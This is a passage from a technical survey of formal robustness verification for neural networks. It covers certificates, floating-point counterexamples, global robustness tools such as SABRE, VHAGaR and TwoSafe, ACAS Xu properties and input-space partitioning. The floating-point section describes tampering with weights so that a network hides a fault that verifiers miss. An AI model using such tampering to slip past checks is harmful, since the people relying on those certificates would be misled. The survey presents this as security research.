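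Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a lecture audience mostly took an altered image of a house for a road and an altered image of the sea for a mountain, again within 8/255. This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. Both works study attacks rather than certificates, but they imply that a classifier with perfect certified accuracy at 8/255 would sometimes have to give the wrong answer.

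A smaller radius avoids these cases but leaves out more harmless changes. Moving a white digit sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, a distance of 1, though no reader would notice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

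The mismatch also affects failed proofs. A verifier may report a counterexample that a person would not consider a mistake, such as a 0 altered until it could pass for a 6, which the network labels a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They used a panel of other networks in place of a human expert and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose.

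For one digit network, the panel excused 48 of 695 counterexamples, or 6.9%. When the researchers checked the panel's decisions by eye, the count rose to 79, or 11% (the paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). For a CIFAR-10 network, the panel excused 12 of 615, and checking by eye raised the count to 35, just under 6%.

These false alarms rarely changed the result for an image. When Afzal and colleagues set the verifier to ignore excusable labels, the number of images it could prove robust on the digit network rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. For most of the others, it found a counterexample with a label that the panel rejected. For cases where one fixed label is too strict, *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) offers weaker properties to certify, including one for tasks where the network gives its top few answers. These led to fewer rejected inputs and higher certified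 accuracy.

### Regions defined by weather, style or learned changes

An obvious reply is to stop measuring pixels and certify against the changes that matter in use, such as fog or a different camera. Few of these changes have a formula, so researchers learn them from examples with a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, define the region around an image x as

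S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here G is the generative model, z is the adjustable part of the code, and μ and σ are networks that set the code's centre and scale for each image. As z varies up to size δ, G produces versions of x with, say, more or less fog. The verifier treats G and the classifier as one network with input z, and proves that the label stays the same for any z in this range. Wu and colleagues used this method to certify classifiers of digits and small photographs against learned changes in brightness, contrast, scale, blur and fog.

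The proof covers only the images that G can produce, so its relevance to real fog depends on G. Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem, under which some small z gives, with high probability, an image within a small distance β of the real foggy one if G's training error is low enough. A real photograph may therefore lie just outside the certified set. Wu and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model. They add that a failed proof at least yields an image that someone can inspect to see whether the classifier or G is at fault. A successful proof yields no such image, so a G that never produces dense fog could go unnoticed.

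*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) covers a wider range of changes, including rain, artistic styles and a face opening or closing its eyes. Its method needs the latent space to have independence, meaning that moving in one direction changes only one feature, and continuity, meaning that the feature changes gradually along the way. With both properties, all versions of a face from open eyes to closed lie on a straight line segment, which a complete verifier can handle with moderate computation. If independence fails, the person's identity may also change along the segment, and a certificate would then require the network to give the wrong answer, as with Tramèr and colleagues' digits.

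*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a generator's latent space, and also to a list of named concepts by flipping some of them at random. The resulting radius is measured in latent distance or in the number of changed concepts. In all three approaches, the region fits the intended change better than a pixel ball does, but it still surrounds a single image. Whether the region contains the right images also has to be tested against real photographs.

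### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs, like Reluplex's, assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers and round after every step. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to construct counterexamples. They took an image that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the certificate barely held. The ball around the darkened image contained a second image whose margin was almost zero. Randomly changing the second image by about two ten-millionths per pixel could make the computed margin negative while keeping the image inside the ball, so the software gave a different answer inside a certified region.

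Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images, using five common ways of computing the network's layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because nobody has bounded the rounding error in such a verifier and whoever designs the network can magnify it.

Their starting images were artificially dark, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images, inside each image's certified radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of how much this matters in practice. Murray attacked a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations exactly and compares the margin with a proven limit on how fast the scores can change. For three normally trained networks, he found false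 certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, he searched through ordinary 8-bit images and refuted none of the test images' certificates.

Murray got a different result after tampering with a digit network's weights. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images now had a differently classified image within the standard radius. After the same kind of tampering with a CIFAR-10 network, Murray refuted 370 of its certificates, or 7.9%.

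Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can miss this kind of tampering, because the order of additions also affects the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built units that respond to such differences and used them to switch on a hidden fault. On the same graphics processor and software, one of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. All ten verifier configurations they tested caught this fault but missed one that depended on precision. Real-number certificates are therefore fairly safe for a network that its owner trained, but much less so for one downloaded from a stranger.

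### Which evidence fills which gap

| What the certificate leaves out | Would a larger radius fix it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the certified regions | No. If the network gives more than one answer, a gap always remains | A proof over the whole input space, or a proven limit on how fast the output changes |
| Whether the answer is correct | No, though in Franco and colleagues' tests wrong answers were less likely to pass | Accuracy on labelled examples from actual use |
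| Whether the input resembles the training data | No. Unfamiliar inputs can have larger radii than familiar ones | A separately tested detector for unfamiliar inputs |
| Small changes that alter the true class | No, it takes in more of them | Human labels for altered images, and a radius chosen to match |
| Harmless changes that are large in pixels | Rarely, and only by also taking in changes that matter | A certificate for that kind of change, with tests of the generative model against real images |
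| Whether a counterexample is a real fault | No, it makes ambiguous images more likely | Expert judgement, or a property that allows several labels |
| Rounding and the order of calculation | Not reliably, and not against tampered weights | A proof that covers the arithmetic of the deployed system |

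## Proofs about every pair of inputs: global robustness

The obvious way to turn local robustness into a global property is to let both inputs vary. With I for the input space and ε for the radius, the definition becomes

∀x, y ∈ I: ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

This means that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. A proof of this would establish local robustness at radius ε for every input at once, but no useful classifier has this property.

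### Why the literal definition fails

Suppose the input space is a box and a classifier assigns different classes to inputs a and b. The straight line from a to b stays inside the box, and we can mark points along it so that neighbouring points are at most ε apart. Since a and b have different classes, at least one neighbouring pair must also have different classes, and that pair violates the definition.

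The argument works for any radius above zero and assumes only that the classifier gives more than one answer. It extends from boxes to any connected input space (one that isn't split into separate pieces), because a chain of short steps links any two points in it.

Stored images don't form a connected space, since an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values, but the argument still applies if ε is at least one pixel step. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 at a time turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck in at most 255 steps, and the classifier has to change its answer at one of those steps. The literal definition could hold only if the possible inputs came in clusters more than ε apart and the class never changed within a cluster.

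In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva prove the result for real-valued inputs. They use the definition of certified robustness from Cohen and colleagues' paper on randomized smoothing, which requires a guarantee around any input. No such guarantee exists on the decision boundary. The small example network rejects (0.5, 0.2) and accepts every input just to its right, so it isn't robust at that point for any positive radius. Izza and Marques-Silva call robustness certification "necessarily futile" and consider the annual verification competition's robustness results incorrect, because every network has such points.

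The theorem is right, but this conclusion is too strong. A competition result concerns one stated region, and it stays true however the network behaves at its decision boundary. The theorem only rules out inferring "robust everywhere" from "robust in these regions". The 2025 conference version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* makes the milder claim that certification "can be ineffective", and acknowledges that most work on robustness implicitly assumes inputs drawn from some distribution. Researchers who want a proof over the whole input space have accepted the theorem and try to prove a weaker property.

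### Limiting the change in output

One weaker property limits how far the output can move. Katz and colleagues used it with Reluplex. A network is (ε, δ)-globally robust if

∀x, y ∈ I: ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ

In a network with several outputs, the condition applies to one chosen output. The property suits controllers, such as an adaptive cruise control system, which should act similarly in similar situations. For classifiers, Izza and Marques-Silva object that two almost equal outputs can still belong to different classes. This is true near the boundary, but limiting how much the output can change still protects inputs with a large enough margin.

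The small network computes f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 2x₁). If x₁ and x₂ each change by at most 0.1, then x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ each change by at most 0.2. The output is the larger of the two, so it also changes by at most 0.2, and the network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust. The network accepts an input when f is above 1, so an input with f above 1.2 stays accepted throughout its perturbation ball of radius 0.1, and one with f below 0.8 stays rejected. Every input with a margin above 0.2 is therefore robust.

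The inputs without a guarantee form a band where f lies between 0.8 and 1.2. We can find its area using the fact that f is at most t exactly when x₁ ≤ t/2 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ t.

- For t = 0.8, x₁ runs from 0 to 0.4 while the greatest allowed x₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The area is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- For t = 1.2, x₁ runs from 0 to 0.6. Up to x₁ = 0.2, the whole height of the square qualifies, which gives 0.2. From there to 0.6, the height falls from 1 to 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The area is 0.52.

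The band therefore covers 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28, or 28% of the square. A cleverer analysis couldn't shrink it. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 lowers f by 0.2, and raising both raises f by 0.2, so the inputs in the band really do have neighbours with the opposite decision. (Near the edges of the square, a shorter step is enough.)

### Exempting inputs with low confidence

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen include the exemption in their definition of robustness. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed change alters its answer on any input that it assigns to that class with a margin of at least δ. They call the smallest δ for which this holds the minimal globally robust bound. For the "accept" class of the small network at radius 0.1, this bound is just above 0.2.

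This is more precise than deriving a margin from an (ε, δ) guarantee. With several classes, one score can fall by δ while another rises by δ, so the guarantee protects only inputs with a margin above 2δ. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also define a targeted version for designers who can tolerate a dog being mistaken for a cat but not for a truck.

Athavale and colleagues express the exemption in terms of confidence. The softmax function turns a network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of these. Confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 0.4 for τ = 0.6 and 2.2 for τ = 0.9. They compare two versions of the property:

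- Asymmetric: if x and y are within ε of each other and the network's confidence on x is above τ, both get the same class.
- Symmetric: the same, but only if the confidence on y is above τ as well.

Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and altering a few pixels makes it 60% confident that the image shows a cat. With τ at 80%, this violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric property is enough if the system rejects every answer below 80%, since it would never act on "cat".

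On the small network, the symmetric version halves the margin required. If the network accepts one input and rejects another, each with a margin above 0.1, their outputs differ by more than 0.2, so the inputs can't be within 0.1 of each other. This cuts the share of the square with too small a margin from 28% to 14.5%. But an attacker can still turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one, so the symmetric guarantee is useful only if unconfident answers are handled differently, for example by having a person review them. Some researchers train the classifier itself to abstain near its decision boundary.

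With either kind of exemption, the computationally demanding proof is done only once. For each new input, the system then runs the network once and checks the margin or confidence, whereas a system based on local certificates has to run a verifier on every input.

### Two copies of one network

To prove any of these properties, a verifier sets up two copies of the network, gives them inputs x and y that are at most ε apart, and compares the outputs. Fairness researchers call this construction a "product network". Two copies have twice as many ReLUs, so n undecided ReLUs per copy can produce 4ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ. Many more ReLUs are also undecided over a whole input space than over a small ball.

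Bounding each copy separately gives poor results. The small network's output ranges from 0 to 2 over the unit square. Even with this exact range for both copies, a verifier can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2, because the range doesn't depend on x and y being close.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, therefore add a variable for the difference between the two copies at every unit and carry bounds on it from layer to layer. Weighted sums are easy, since the bias cancels and the differences simply pass through the weights. For a ReLU, suppose its input differs by Δ between the copies. Its output then differs by something between 0 and Δ, because a ReLU never stretches a difference or reverses its sign. If Δ ranges from a negative l to a positive u, two straight lines enclose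 every possibility:

l(u − Δ)/(u − l) ≤ difference in output ≤ u(Δ − l)/(u − l)

In the small network, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The input to the sum unit is never negative, so its output differs by exactly Δ₁ + Δ₂. The input to the difference unit differs by Δ₁ − Δ₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output differs by at most (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 + 0.1. Adding the two gives

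difference in f ≤ 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.3

This bound is much closer to the true limit of 0.2 than the bound of 2 from separate copies, though it is still not exact. In Wang and colleagues' own two-input example, the true limit is also 0.2. Separate copies gave a bound of 1.5 or more, and the interleaved encoding gave 0.3 or slightly less.

Their motivation comes from control systems. Showing that a vehicle won't collide in the next three seconds requires a guarantee about sensor readings that don't exist yet, so nobody can certify them one at a time. They used their bounds to verify the safety of a control loop that includes a vision network. They also computed bounds for networks of more than 5,000 neurons in 5 hours, whereas exact methods couldn't handle more than 64 in a day. However, the method always returns some value of δ, so network size alone doesn't show whether the guarantee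 is tight enough to use.

### Splitting on the difference

RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, uses the same two lines and tightens them with information about each copy. For instance, Fukuda and colleagues explain that if a ReLU's input is negative in both copies, both outputs are zero and so is their difference. When the bounds are still too loose, RaVeN has no way to refine them.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool SABRE, from August 2026, adds branch and bound, but it splits on the sign of the difference between the two copies' inputs to a ReLU instead of the sign of a single input. The small network shows why this helps:

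- If Δ₁ − Δ₂ is positive or zero, the difference unit's output rises by at most Δ₁ − Δ₂, so f rises by at most 2Δ₁, which is at most 0.2.
- If Δ₁ − Δ₂ is negative, the difference unit's output can't rise, so f rises by at most Δ₁ + Δ₂, which is again at most 0.2.

By symmetry, f can't fall by more than 0.2 either, so a single split closes the gap between 0.3 and 0.2. In larger networks the choice of split matters. SABRE uses the dual of a linear program to estimate how much each candidate split would tighten the final bound, and picks the best. Choosing splits this way added 67 ACAS Xu problems to RaVeN's total, while choosing them at random added only 44.

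Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. RaVeN ran first, and the other methods ran only on the problems it left unsolved. The last column gives the better of two methods that split on single ReLUs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
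| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 102 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE did worse than single-ReLU splitting on CIFAR-10, mainly at the smallest radius, 1/256, where it added 5 problems and single-ReLU splitting added 16. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR-10 network's many undecided ReLUs. When the differences between the copies are already small, each split removes little of the error. At 3/256, SABRE did better, adding 8 problems while the alternatives added 4.

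SABRE remains incomplete, so more time would not necessarily solve the other 498 problems. Fixing the sign of a difference removes less error than fixing the sign of a ReLU's input. If Δ is positive, the outputs can still differ by anything from 0 to Δ, so some error can remain after every split. Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because the tool usually runs out of time before it runs out of useful splits.

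Most of these tests also cover less than the word "global" suggests. In the 587 image problems, the input space is a small box around one image, extending at most 12/256 in each direction for the digits and CIFAR-10, and the proofs cover all pairs of inputs in that box. Only the ACAS Xu problems use operating ranges from the application.

### The smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool VHAGaR searches for the minimal globally robust bound over the full space of possible images. It uses mixed-integer programming, with a binary variable for each undecided ReLU in both copies of the network. A solver can't handle "for every input" directly, so VHAGaR looks for the largest margin at which the network can still be fooled on some input. This margin differs from the minimal bound only by the computer's rounding precision.

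The solver approaches this number from both sides, raising a lower bound with each successful attack on an input and lowering an upper bound with proofs. Stopping the search early still gives a valid result. Every input above the upper bound is provably robust, there is a known counterexample at the lower bound, and the answer is unknown between the two.

VHAGaR saves time by finding units whose values are related in the two copies. For example, if the allowed change blackens one corner of an image, units that don't receive that corner have identical values in both copies, so the two copies of each unit can share a switch. VHAGaR also starts with an attack on up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins, which quickly gives a good lower bound. Together, these steps made it 78.6 times as fast as the plain encoding.

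In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons against pixel changes, brightness, contrast, blackened squares, arbitrary patches, shifts and rotations. They allowed three hours for each pair of classes. For comparison, they extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to search for the same number. The average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for their own method and 154.7 for Marabou. In all the main tests, Marabou's average upper bound was higher than any margin the network could produce, so it typically proved nothing about any input.

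VHAGaR's own bounds varied in usefulness. For a digit classifier with 550 neurons and a radius of 0.05, it had narrowed the answer to between 23% and 44% of the largest possible margin after three hours. The most confident real digits reached only about 30%, so the proof covered few of them, if any. The result was better for a network with 2,077 neurons, where VHAGaR found a bound of 25% in about five minutes and the most confident real digits reached 42%. But for shifts of one to three pixels, the bounds for both networks were above 90%, far higher than the margin of any real digit.

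The bounds can also show where a network is weak. When a small square in the middle of the image was blackened, the 550-neuron classifier needed a margin of only 2 to guarantee that a 5 would not become a 4, but a margin of 13 to guarantee that it would not become a 0.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also compared VHAGaR with dataset sampling, which checks 70,000 images and records the highest margin at which the classifier can be fooled on one of them. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high on average, so a dataset is a poor guide to the worst case over all possible images. But VHAGaR's counterexamples may be images that look like noise, so the result doesn't show that the classifier is nine times as easy to fool on real digits as the sample suggests.

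Excluding such images would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen say generally doesn't exist. A successful proof still covers the meaningful images along with the rest.

### Proofs with confidence thresholds

Athavale and colleagues' tool TwoSafe, from June 2026, uses zonotopes, with their symbols between −1 and 1. The difficulty is to describe two inputs that are close together but can lie anywhere in the input space. If both copies use the same symbols, the inputs are always equal and the verifier misses every real perturbation. With entirely separate symbols, it forgets that they are close. TwoSafe gives the inputs one symbol in common and one each of their own. For an input between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1,

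x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁  and  y = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂

The common symbol e₀ moves the pair across the whole range. The two inputs differ by 0.05e₁ − 0.05e₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This covers exactly the pairs of inputs in the range that are within 0.1 of each other.

When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a symbol. Splitting e₀ at zero gives the overlapping input ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, so every close pair lies within at least one of them. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would be unsound, because neither half contains both 0.48 and 0.52. Athavale and colleagues checked the proofs for the encoding and the splitting rule in Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. This rules out errors in those proofs but not bugs or rounding errors in TwoSafe.

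TwoSafe then uses a linear program to check, for every two classes j and k, whether one copy could confidently predict j while the other predicts k. If this is impossible for every pair of classes, the property holds. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved the property in each setting, with the running time. The lowest threshold it tried was 0.6, and the time limit was two hours.

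| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

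The previous tool for this property, by some of the same researchers, had handled at most 15 ReLUs. On the larger networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

The activity result is the most impressive, since it covers the full range of all 561 input features. At radius 0.01, which is 1/200 of each feature's range, no two neighbouring inputs get different answers with confidence above 0.9. At a confidence threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample in 11 seconds. However, the network was a favourable case because its training had penalised large weights, which is known to make verification easier. TwoSafe proved all its properties for this network without any splitting.

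The ACAS Xu proof covers only a small part of the input space, because three of the five inputs could vary only within narrow ranges. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that part on which the network reaches the required confidence. If there is none, the property is true only because it applies to no inputs, and proving it doesn't show how the network behaves. They did find such inputs for the other networks.

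### Coverage and scale

A global proof holds even for inputs that nobody anticipated, including those an attacker chooses, as long as they lie in the stated space and exceed the threshold. Like a local certificate, though, it doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies all the definitions above.

Global proofs are also still limited to much smaller networks than local ones. The largest network in VHAGaR's tests had 2,077 neurons, whereas local verifiers handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. Global proofs can also take far longer on the same kind of network. The best tools in the 2026 competition solved every ACAS Xu problem in under two minutes, but TwoSafe needed almost two hours for one global property on part of the input space.

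Much of this computation is due to the size of the region. When Fukuda and colleagues let only an eighth of an image classifier's inputs vary, an average of about 17 of the 2,068 ReLUs in its two copies were undecided. When they let all the inputs vary, still only within a small box around a single image, the average rose to 406, and SABRE solved 24 of 45 problems instead of 41.

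## Checking the whole input space piece by piece

Bounds on a network's output get tighter as the input region shrinks, because fewer ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs. A verifier can therefore cut the input space into pieces and try to prove the property on each one. If the pieces cover the whole space and every proof succeeds, the property holds for every input.

The small example network accepts every input with x₁ of at least 0.6, but interval bounds can't prove this in one step. Over the whole region they put the output at 0.6 or more, and acceptance requires more than 1. On a box where x₁ is at least a and x₂ runs from c to d, the interval bound is

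output ≥ a + c + max(0, a − d)

With a = 0.6, four strips are enough:

| Range of x₂ | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.6 + 0 + 0.45 = 1.05 |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.05 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.05 |
| 0.45 to 1 | 0.6 + 0.45 + 0 = 1.05 |

A counterexample in any strip would refute the property for the whole region, though the proofs for the other strips would remain valid. If the verifier ran out of time on the last strip, the property would be proven on 45% of the region by volume, but most inputs that arise in use could fall in the other 55%.

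Checking each piece separately can miss violations of relational properties, because two nearby inputs can lie in different pieces. Every relevant pair must therefore lie together in at least one piece, which is why TwoSafe's pieces overlap. Some fairness tools also divide the input space.

### How the number of pieces grows

Cutting the range of each of n inputs into ten equal parts gives 10ⁿ boxes. With five inputs, that makes 100,000 boxes, which would take about 56 hours to check at two seconds each. A small greyscale image with 784 pixels would need 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Cutting each pixel's range in half instead would still give about 10²³⁶ boxes.

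Adaptive splitting avoids much of this work by cutting a piece only when its proof fails. The four strips above, for example, never divide x₁, and the last strip is more than three times as tall as the others. A regular grid of side 0.1 would use 40 boxes for the same region. Adaptive splitting saves the most work when only a few inputs matter and the property holds by a wide margin.

Adaptive splitting helps much less along a decision boundary. A box that crosses the boundary contains inputs with different answers, so no proof can assign it a single answer. In five dimensions, a flat boundary perpendicular to one axis can cross 10,000 of the 100,000 boxes. Halving the side of each box cuts the undecided volume from 10% to 5%, but raises the number of undecided boxes to 160,000.

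### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks are well suited to this approach because they have only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. *MUC-G4* (2025) gives the turn rates as 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.

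The full system also depends on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and on the previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that the designers picked a few values of each and trained a separate network for every combination. Nine time values and five advisories give 45 networks, so the input space was already divided before verification began.

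Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in the Reluplex paper. The 2026 verification competition tested the first four on all 45 networks and the others on one network each. Ladner and colleagues report these results, with no problem left undecided:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 0 |
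| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | Straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | Straight ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Near, approaching from the left | Strong right is best | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Far away | "Clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 0 |
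| 7 | Large vertical separation | A strong turn is never best | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left is best | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Near, previous advice weak right | Strong left is best | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Far away | "Clear of conflict" is best | 1 | 0 |

The refutations of properties 3 and 4 are less worrying than they look. They come from three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of their own tests of these properties. Those networks handle encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for some time, so "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice.

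Vibecheck, one of the three tools that solved every problem, typically took one to five seconds per problem. One of the hardest problems, a proof of property 2, took Vibecheck 18 seconds and α,β-CROWN 13 seconds.

Even a complete set of results leaves most of the input space unchecked, because most of the properties apply only in a small box. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, out of a range that extends to about 60,000, and its limits on the two angles are similarly narrow. Its box is about one 40-millionth of a network's input space. Property 7 is the only one that covers a network's entire input space, and it is false. Reluplex ran out of time on it, but α,β-CROWN later found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

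A specification for the whole space does exist, since the networks are compressed versions of a large lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that checked networks against this table. The study fixed both speeds, set the time to loss of vertical separation to zero, and divided the space of the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes. It ran a fast verifier on each box first, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes left undecided.

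Where no proof succeeded, the system stores the table's own entries in a "safety net". It checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the input lies in a proven box. The combined system therefore agrees with the table throughout the reduced space, even though the two networks in the study agreed with it only 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored entries took up at most 162 kilobytes, compared with more than 100 megabytes for the networks.

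Christensen and colleagues use the same design for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. They run the network on every grid point of the table and store the answers it gets wrong. This guarantees correct outputs at every grid point and needs no verifier, but unlike the proofs for boxes, it doesn't cover inputs between the points.

### Following the network's linear pieces

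A ReLU network's own linear pieces offer another way to divide the input space. Each piece is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, inside which no ReLU's input changes sign. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that visits every piece:

1. Start from any input and record which ReLUs are on (1) and which are off (0).
2. Flip one digit of this code and use a linear program to check whether any input in the region has the new code.
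3. If one does, add the new piece to a queue. Repeat for the other digits.
4. Take the next piece from the queue and continue until the queue is empty.

For a network with several layers, the algorithm finds the first layer's pieces, then uses each later layer to divide them further. Xu and colleagues prove that it finds every piece in a bounded convex region. The network is linear on each piece, so its highest and lowest outputs there are easy to find.

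On the unit square, the small network has only two pieces, with codes 11 and 10, which meet along the line x₁ = x₂. The sum unit never changes sign inside the square, so the algorithm can drop it in advance and flip only the digit for the difference unit.

Xu and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 ReLUs. The ReLUs allow about a million codes, but only 91 correspond to real pieces within the input range. The number of pieces rises quickly with the number of inputs. A single layer of 300 ReLUs can divide a five-dimensional space into up to 20 billion pieces. Xu and colleagues recommend traversing bounded regions because of this growth and because a network's behaviour is often unreliable far from its training data.

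Related methods are still in use. The verifier nnenum passes a whole region forward through the layers and splits it wherever a ReLU could be either active or inactive. In the 2026 competition, it solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, with one penalty, but only 1,378 of the 3,373 problems overall.

### Regions drawn around data

Dividing the space into boxes or linear pieces does not account for which inputs are likely. DeepSafe, a method that Gopinath, Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from labelled data instead. It clusters the data, splits any cluster that contains more than one label, and draws a region around each resulting cluster. A verifier then checks whether the network gives the cluster's label throughout the region. If that check fails, a weaker proof may still show that the network never gives one particular wrong label there.

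DeepSafe found many safe regions and some adversarial inputs on ACAS Xu and a digit classifier. Its regions are larger than typical perturbation balls, and the data determine their size. But it doesn't check the gaps between clusters, so its coverage is partial by design. It also assumes that a whole region should have the same label as the examples inside it.

*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that groups inputs by the ReLUs they activate. From these groups it infers rules of the form "whenever these units are on and those are off, the network gives this answer", which a verifier can try to prove. The ACAS Xu example uses 288,165 training inputs. A proven rule covers every input with those activations, including inputs far from any example in the data.

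### Working backwards from the output

Another approach starts from an output and computes its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. If the preimage of a dangerous output contains no input from a given region, that region is safe. Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026). This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether one exists.

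Practical tools approximate the preimage, the set of inputs that give a specified output. An inner approximation contains only inputs that provably give that output, while an outer approximation contains all inputs that give it and possibly others. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which computes both from linear bounds.

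On the small network, the preimage of "accept" takes up 62.5% of the unit square. The linear lower bound on the output is (1 + λ)x₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, so the network accepts every input for which this bound exceeds 1. This inner approximation covers half the square, or 80% of the preimage, for any λ, because the line where the bound equals 1 always passes through the centre of the square. Splitting the square on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes the bound exact on both sides, so the two approximations together give the full preimage.

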